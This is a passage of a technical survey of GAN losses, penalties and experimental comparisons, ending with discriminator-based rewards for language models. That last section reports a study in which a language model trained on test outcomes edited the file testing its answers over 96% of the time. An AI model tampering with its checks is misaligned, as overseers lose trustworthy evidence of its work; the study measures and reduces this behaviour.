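Without the penalty, the maximum jumps from −log 4 to −log 2 as soon as θ moves away from zero. The penalty makes it rise smoothly instead, from the same minimum. So besides damping the rotation, the penalty gives the generator a better objective.

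The penalties in WGAN-GP (the Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty) and a related method, DRAGAN, push the size of the discriminator's slope towards 1. The solution of the Dirac-GAN requires a slope of 0, so neither method converges there. Training does converge when noise is added to both real and generated samples, because a sloping discriminator then misclassifies some of them. For the log loss, the rotation disappears when the variance of the noise reaches 2.

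For general GANs, Mescheder and colleagues use the penalty

R₁ = (γ/2) E_p[‖∇_x v(x)‖²],

or the same average over generated samples, called R₂. They prove that training with either converges if it starts close enough to a solution and uses small enough learning rates. The theorem assumes that the generator can match the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from that match. It says nothing about training that starts far away, or about a generator that can only approximate the data.

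On four two-dimensional problems, R₁ and R₂ did slightly better than WGAN-GP or no penalty. R₁ also made it possible to train on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet and on face images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, where unpenalised training soon lost most of the variety in its samples.

### The discriminator's architecture as part of the objective

*A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (Franceschi, de Bézenac et al., 2022) points out that, in the usual theory, an unrestricted discriminator trained on finite samples has no defined gradient at those samples, although the generator needs that gradient to learn. The loss determines the discriminator's values only at the training samples, while the gradient also depends on the values nearby. In a real GAN, the network's architecture and training determine those nearby values, so the analysis should include both.

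To include them, the paper uses the neural tangent kernel k(x, y), which measures how much a gradient step that raises the network's output at y also raises it at x. The kernel stays fixed during training if the network is infinitely wide. Under suitable conditions on the architecture, the trained discriminator then has a well-defined gradient at generated samples, even if they do not overlap the data.

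We can work out the start of training directly. Suppose that the score v is zero everywhere and the discriminator uses a margin-based loss φ. After a short training time t, its score is approximately

v(x) = −tφ′(0) × [E_p k(x, y) − E_q k(x, y)],

where both averages are over y. The score is high near the data and low near the generated samples, and the kernel determines what "near" means. If the generator minimises −E_q[v], it follows the gradient of a positive multiple of the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

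MMD² = E k(x, x′) − 2 E k(x, y) + E k(y, y′),

where x and x′ are independent draws from the data, and y and y′ from the generator.

The classification loss affects the formula only through φ′(0), which is −½ for the log loss and −1 for the hinge and exponential losses. The losses that give Jensen–Shannon, total variation and squared Hellinger therefore all move the generator in the same direction at first, and their directions begin to differ only as the scores move away from zero. The unconstrained Wasserstein GAN objective is linear in the score, so the formula remains exact throughout training, and Franceschi and colleagues show that the generator then moves down the gradient of the MMD.

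In the Dirac-GAN, the kernel is k(x, y) = xy, so MMD² = θ². If the discriminator restarted from ψ = 0 before every generator step and trained briefly, the sample would move steadily towards 0. The sample circles 0 instead because the discriminator keeps its slope from one round to the next.

Real networks have finite width, and their kernel changes as they learn new features. The theory is therefore more accurate for a wide discriminator over a short period of training than for a whole training run.

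### Keeping the density ratio without a divergence

In MonoFlow, Yi and colleagues describe training as a flow of samples towards higher density ratios. Under this view, the discriminator still has to learn about the ratio, but its loss does not need to equal a divergence.

This view helps to explain why a badly trained discriminator can still be useful. Suppose that samples can move freely and that each moves in the direction ∇_x v at a positive speed factor s. Then KL(q ‖ p) changes at the rate

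−E_q[s ∇_x v · ∇_x log u].

The divergence falls as long as the discriminator's slope points on average towards higher true ratios, even if its estimate of the ratio is very wrong. This average weights each sample by s and by the steepness of both the discriminator and the true ratio.

In the earlier example of two Gaussians with means 0 and 6, the true log-ratio has slope −6 and equals −18 at x = 6, the centre of the generated samples. A barely trained discriminator might have a slope of −0.5 and a score of −1.5 there, overestimating the density ratio by a factor of about 15 million. With the generator loss −v, the samples still move in the right direction, but KL(q ‖ p) falls at a rate of 3, compared with 36 for the exact log-ratio.

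The condition also limits where MonoFlow applies. If the distributions do not overlap, ∇_x log u is undefined, and something else, such as a Lipschitz constraint or the network's kernel, must determine the direction. If the discriminator lags behind the generator, its gradient can also point the wrong way, as it does in the Dirac-GAN for half of each cycle around the equilibrium.

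## How much does the choice of loss matter in experiments?

In most published comparisons, the loss matters less than the regularisation, the architecture and the amount of tuning. The clearest exceptions come from experiments that hold almost everything else fixed. On a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image, replacing the log loss with a relativistic loss raised the number of kinds the generator produced from 693 to 1,000. In one-step generators trained to imitate diffusion models, replacing reverse KL with another divergence improved the usual image-quality score by 9 or 10%.

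### The first f-GAN experiments

Nowozin and colleagues trained the same pair of networks on MNIST with eight objectives, for one hour each. To estimate the likelihood of the test images, they drew about 16,000 images from each generator and fitted a smooth density to them. The table gives the average log-likelihood, where higher is better.

| Training objective | Log-likelihood (nats) | Standard error |
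|---|---|---|
| Pearson chi-squared | 429 | 6 |
| KL(p ‖ q) | 416 | 6 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 367 | 8 |
| KL(q ‖ p) | 319 | 8 |
| Original GAN | 305 | 9 |
| Neyman chi-squared | 300 | 8 |
| Squared Hellinger | −708 | 18 |
| Jeffreys | −2101 | 30 |

They doubted these numbers. In 784 dimensions, an accurate estimate would need more samples than is feasible, and repeated runs differed by up to 50 nats, far more than expected from the standard errors. A density fitted to the 60,000 training images scored 502, higher than every generator, so a model that memorised its training data would also score well.

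Two rows of the table provide another estimate of the noise. With the activation that Nowozin and colleagues list for Jensen–Shannon, the objective is

E_p[log 2 + log D] + E_q[log 2 + log(1 − D)],

where D is the sigmoid of the raw score. This is the original GAN objective plus log 4, so the two versions have identical gradients. Their scores still differ by 62 nats. KL(p ‖ q) and Pearson are only 49 and 62 nats above Jensen–Shannon, so the experiment can't rank these three divergences.

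The table's divergence labels may also be misleading. If Nowozin and colleagues used their non-saturating update in this experiment, the generator in the row labelled KL(p ‖ q) was following the gradient of KL(q ‖ p).

The squared Hellinger and Jeffreys runs did much worse than noise can explain, but the divergence may not be the cause. When Nowozin and colleagues used convolutional networks on 168,103 LSUN photographs of classrooms, they judged the samples from the squared Hellinger objective to be as realistic as those from KL(p ‖ q) and the original GAN. They based this judgement on 16 images per objective, which could reveal a failure but not a moderate loss of variety.

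### Tuning budgets and regularisation

One loss can look better than another just because the chosen settings suit it. *On Output Activation Functions for Adversarial Losses* (Dong and Yang, 2019) reviews three larger comparisons that address this problem. Lucic and colleagues (2018) found that seven GAN models could all reach similar scores with enough computation for tuning. Kurach and colleagues (2019) tested four losses with different regularisers. Spectral normalisation improved sample quality for all four, while the gradient penalty needed extensive tuning to work well. Fedus and colleagues had already found that a non-saturating GAN could match a Wasserstein GAN when both used the same gradient penalty.

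These studies each covered only five to ten combinations of loss and regulariser, because training image generators takes a lot of compute. To test more, Dong and Yang used a task that needs less. Their generator takes an MNIST digit and predicts its label, while the discriminator receives an image with a label and classifies the label as either the true one or the generator's prediction. The generator's error rate measures how well the loss works.

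Dong and Yang combined twelve losses with fourteen regularisers, for 168 combinations, and found no loss that was best in every comparison. A relativistic hinge loss had the lowest error rate when combined with a penalty that pushes the discriminator's slope near the data towards a fixed value. When each loss was paired with its best regulariser, the hinge loss significantly outperformed the log loss. When each was paired with its worst, the most robust was an asymmetric loss that Dong and Yang had designed without any divergence in mind. Spectral normalisation made every gradient penalty more robust.

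The loss affected the results here, but how much depended on the regulariser. Dong and Yang acknowledge that the results may not carry over to image generation. Predicting one of ten labels doesn't test whether a generator covers a varied dataset, which is where divergences should differ most in theory.

### Tuning the loss itself

Welfert and colleagues give the discriminator and the generator separate α-losses and tune the parameter of each. They report that, on synthetic data arranged as a ring of two-dimensional Gaussians, this tuning reduced vanishing and exploding gradients and made the generator less likely to miss some of the Gaussians.

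They also trained on Celeb-A, a dataset of celebrity faces, and on LSUN Classroom. There they measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the most common score for image generators. To calculate it, one passes real and generated images through a pre-trained image classifier and compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the resulting features:

FID = ‖μ_p − μ_q‖² + tr(Σ_p + Σ_q − 2(Σ_pΣ_q)^½).

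Lower is better. FID is not an f-divergence, so a generator can improve on the divergence it follows and still get a worse FID.

With tuned α-losses, FID depended less on the learning rate and the number of training epochs than it did for the original GAN or the least-squares GAN. This makes those two settings easier to tune, which fits the finding of Lucic and colleagues that the losses perform similarly when the tuning budget is large enough. However, α itself must also be tuned.

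Part of the advantage may come from the size of the updates. In the earlier example with outliers, a lower α for the discriminator weakened the push on both outliers and typical samples. With plain gradient descent, a lower learning rate for the generator would have much the same effect.

### Loss and penalty in a recent GAN

The StyleGAN series, whose design many later GANs adopted, uses the non-saturating log loss with the R₁ penalty on the discriminator's slope at real images. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues proposed a new baseline, R3GAN, in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025). It replaces the log loss on single images with the relativistic log loss on pairs, and adds the R₂ penalty on the slope at generated images.

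The relativistic loss goes back to Jolicoeur-Martineau's *The relativistic discriminator* (2018), which reported that it made training more stable and improved the samples. GANs trained with it could also generate plausible 256 by 256 images from only 2,011 training examples, when the original and least-squares GANs could not. But Huang and colleagues point out that the pairwise version performed poorly in her experiments without regularisation, and they prove that it doesn't always converge.

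The Dirac-GAN shows why. Its discriminator always scores the data 0, so the relativistic objective is −log(1 + e^(ψθ)), which differs from the original only by the constant log 2. The weights therefore circle the solution as before. Huang and colleagues prove that adding either penalty makes training converge if it starts close enough to the solution.

The next experiment tested the loss and the penalties separately on StackedMNIST. Each image in this dataset combines three digits, one per colour channel, which gives 1,000 equally common combinations. A digit classifier counts how many of these combinations the generator produces. The last column gives the reverse KL divergence between the generator's distribution over combinations and the uniform distribution.

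| Loss | Penalties | Combinations produced | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Original GAN | R₁ and R₂ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | R₁ only | training diverged | – |
| Original GAN | R₁ only | training diverged | – |

Training succeeded or failed depending on the penalties, while the loss determined how much of the data the generator covered. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 did not prevent the failure of the relativistic loss with R₁ alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that a powerful discriminator can memorise the real images, so a penalty at those images does little to restrain it elsewhere. Consistent with this, the discriminator's slope at generated images exploded when training diverged. Since R₁ alone works for StyleGAN, the need for R₂ must also depend on the networks and the data.

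The generator trained with the original loss also produced its 693 combinations unevenly. Equal frequencies would give a reverse KL of log(1000/693) = 0.37, well below the measured 0.927.

Huang and colleagues argue that coverage differs because an ordinary discriminator can separate real from generated samples with a single boundary, and the generator can then push all its samples just past that boundary. A relativistic discriminator prevents this by comparing each generated sample with individual real ones. They rely on a proof by Sun and colleagues that the relativistic objective has no local minima where the generator misses modes, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee that gradient descent finds the global minimum.

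An optimal discriminator gives the same density ratio under both losses, up to a constant factor in the relativistic case. The improvement must therefore come from the generator's loss or from how training proceeds when the discriminator is not optimal. The experiment does not separate these two causes, and it reports only one result per loss.

### Loss and architecture

On photographs of faces, the change of loss had a much smaller effect. Huang and colleagues removed StyleGAN2's special features, changed the loss, and then modernised the networks. They kept the number of weights roughly constant and trained each version until the discriminator had seen 5 million real images, which gave these results on the FFHQ dataset at 256 by 256 pixels:

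| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without its special features | 12.46 |
| With the relativistic loss and both penalties | 11.65 |
| With a modern residual architecture | 9.95 |
| With wider blocks (final R3GAN design) | 7.05 |

FID fell by 5.41 from the stripped-down version to the final one. The new loss and penalty account for 0.81 of this, or 15%, and the architecture accounts for the rest. The order of the changes may make the loss's contribution look smaller than it is, because Huang and colleagues say that its stability allowed them to modernise the networks. Testing this would require a version with the new architecture and the old loss, which their sequence doesn't include.

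Longer training with tuned settings then lowered R3GAN's FID from 7.05 to 2.75, about five times the improvement from the new loss and penalty. Fully trained StyleGAN2 reaches 3.78. A comparison that stops early or uses untuned settings can therefore easily hide a loss's real effect or show an effect that the loss didn't cause.

Other researchers have adopted R3GAN. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses it to generate images of embryos, citing its stability and image quality.

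### A comparison on network traffic

In *Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification and Statistical Evaluation of Adversarial Learning*, Zarkadis and Douligeris (2026) compared GAN losses on tabular data instead of images. Their dataset has about 170,000 records of network traffic with 88 features each, and they trained every model for 20 epochs. Their quality score averages how well the synthetic data reproduce the distribution of each feature and the correlations between features.

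| Model | Quality score |
|---|---|
| GAN, squared Hellinger | 49.9% |
| Wasserstein GAN | 57.1% |
| Original GAN | 60.4% |
| GAN, KL(p ‖ q) | 63.6% |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 63.6% |
| Conditional GAN, basic version | 75.8% |
| Conditional GAN with a mixture model for the features | 98.9% |

The first five models score between 50% and 64%. The two conditional GANs, which also receive the traffic type as an input, score much higher, and the gap between the two is larger than the range across the first five.

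The ranking of the losses is weak evidence. The KL GAN and the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty have identical scores to two decimal places on this measure and a second one, so one row may be a copying error. The original GAN's discriminator loss also fell to zero during training, which suggests that regularisation or different settings might have changed its score.

### One discriminator loss, several divergences

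The methods above change the discriminator's and generator's losses together, so their effects can't be separated. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* provides a cleaner test with its method, f-distill. As described earlier, the one-step generator follows the difference between the teacher model's gradient and its own, multiplied by the weight u² f″(u).

The discriminator supplies the density ratio u in this weight. It always uses the log loss, on real and generated images with added noise, so changing the divergence changes only the weight. The discriminator compares the generator's distribution with that of the real data, but the formula uses the teacher's distribution in place of the real data's, so the method assumes that the teacher's distribution is close to the real one.

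The next table gives results on CIFAR-10, ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, and text-to-image generation with COCO prompts. It lists the weights up to a constant factor. Recall measures variety as the share of real images that resemble at least one generated image.

| Divergence | Weight | CIFAR-10 FID | CIFAR-10 recall | ImageNet FID | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softened reverse KL | 1/(1 + u) | 2.21 | 0.60 | – | – |
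| KL(q ‖ p) | 1 | 2.13 | 0.60 | 1.27 | 8.17 |
| Jensen–Shannon | u/(1 + u) | 2.00 | 0.62 | 1.16 | 7.42 |
| Squared Hellinger | √u | 1.99 | 0.63 | – | – |
| Jeffreys | 1 + u | 2.05 | 0.62 | – | – |
| KL(p ‖ q) | u | 1.92 | 0.62 | 1.21 | – |
| GAN loss alone | – | 2.60 | – | 1.88 | – |

On each dataset, the best alternative has an FID 9 or 10% below that of reverse KL. The CIFAR-10 results also follow the theory quite closely. FID improves as the weight shifts from samples where the generator puts too much mass towards samples where it puts too little. The softened reverse KL, which the usual non-saturating GAN follows, does worst. Jeffreys lies between the two KL divergences, as expected, because its weight is the sum of theirs.

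KL(p ‖ q) does best on CIFAR-10, but Jensen–Shannon does best on ImageNet. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* attributes this to the variance of the sample weights. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 2 apart, the variance of the weight divided by its squared mean is 54 for KL(p ‖ q) and 1.2 for Jensen–Shannon. A few samples therefore dominate each KL update, even though the paper's method, f-distill, rescales the weights to reduce this.

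Better coverage of the data may not be the main reason for the improvement, since recall rises only from 0.60 to 0.62–0.63 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.65 to 0.66 on ImageNet. The paper's second explanation is that the teacher's gradients are unreliable where real images are rare. The weights for Jensen–Shannon and KL(p ‖ q) are small there, so the teacher's errors affect the generator less. In a check on 6,400 generated samples, the weights tended to be smaller where the two gradients differed most.

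All the f-distill versions also give the generator an ordinary GAN loss, so none of them minimises its f-divergence alone. In the text-to-image experiment, the early density ratios were too inaccurate to use, so training with Jensen–Shannon started from a model already trained with reverse KL. Some of the improvement on COCO may come from that earlier training.

Here too, the implementation can matter more than the divergence. Training with only a GAN loss gave an ImageNet FID of 1.88 in the paper's own experiment, but 1.16 with another group's method, GDD-I. GDD-I's FID equals the best f-distill result, although its recall is lower, at 0.60.

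### Distillation without a discriminator

*Intrinsic Distribution Matching*, the text-to-image method mentioned earlier, uses the reverse KL update, which needs no density ratio and therefore no discriminator. The generator network itself estimates both gradients in the update, the teacher's when it receives the prompt's vector and its own when it receives that vector with the sign reversed.

Liu and colleagues added a second loss that matches the means and standard deviations of features in generated images to those in reference images. They measured the effect of each loss by removing it from a model with 6 billion parameters and evaluating the model on two benchmarks. GenEval tests whether an image contains the objects, colours and positions in the prompt, and LongText-CN tests how well a model renders long Chinese texts.

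| Losses used | GenEval | LongText-CN |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 77.81 | 94.25 |
| Reverse KL only | 77.46 | 93.87 |
| Feature statistics only | 76.90 | 93.33 |
| Neither | 76.24 | 92.70 |

Removing reverse KL lowers the GenEval score by 0.91 points, compared with 0.35 for removing the feature statistics. Liu and colleagues did not try replacing reverse KL with another divergence. The f-distill results suggest that this could help, but the method would then need to estimate the density ratio, which requires a discriminator or some substitute.

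### Discriminator rewards for language models

The same correspondence applies when the generator is a language model and the discriminator's output serves as a reward. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) uses it to teach models to solve tasks the way people do. An automatic check, such as unit tests, determines whether an answer is correct. A discriminator trained with the log loss estimates the probability D that a correct answer came from the human demonstrations. The reward is zero for an incorrect answer and g(D) for a correct one, where g is a function the designer chooses.

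In a bug-fixing task, this method raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping the edits about as small as human ones. Training on the unit tests alone also improved accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite whole programs. In another task, the model could cheat by editing the file that tested its answers. When trained on the test results alone, it cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. With the discriminator, it cheated 1% of the time. The demonstrations in that task came from another language model, and 10% of them contained cheating.

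Damani and colleagues derive a divergence for each of four choices of g by calculating the average reward at the optimal discriminator. But the update treats the discriminator as fixed, so we can again use the gradient test, with minus the reward as the generator's loss. In the table, p is the distribution of demonstrations, q is the distribution of the model's correct answers, and m = (p + q)/2.

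| Reward g(D) | At the optimum | Divergence from the average reward | Divergence that the update follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(D/(1 − D)) | log u | KL(q ‖ p) | KL(q ‖ p) |
| −log(1 − D) | log(1 + u) | KL(q ‖ m) | 2 JS(p, q) |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | √u | squared Hellinger | squared Hellinger |
| D | u/(1 + u) | triangular discrimination | KL(p ‖ m) |

The last column assumes that the share of correct answers stays the same. The second reward is the negative of the generator's loss in the original zero-sum GAN. In the running example with the reward D, the negative of the average reward has a derivative of −0.297 when the discriminator adapts, but the update uses −0.330. Following either derivative raises the share of A, so mislabelling the divergence doesn't change the direction of the update here.

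Damani and colleagues chose g(D) = D for other reasons. In an ordinary GAN, adding a constant to the generator's loss does not affect training. Here, an incorrect answer always receives zero, so adding a constant to the reward for correct answers would change the difference between the two. With the reward log(D/(1 − D)), a correct answer that the discriminator recognises as machine-written receives less than zero, so the model would do better to answer incorrectly. The reward D avoids this because it is always positive, and it also limits the variance of the updates because it never exceeds 1.

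All the experiments use g(D) = D, so they do not measure the effect of changing the divergence. One story-writing task tested different inputs to the discriminator. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories fluctuated during training. When it read short summaries of plot, style and tone, training was more stable and the model's stories won more comparisons with human-written ones.
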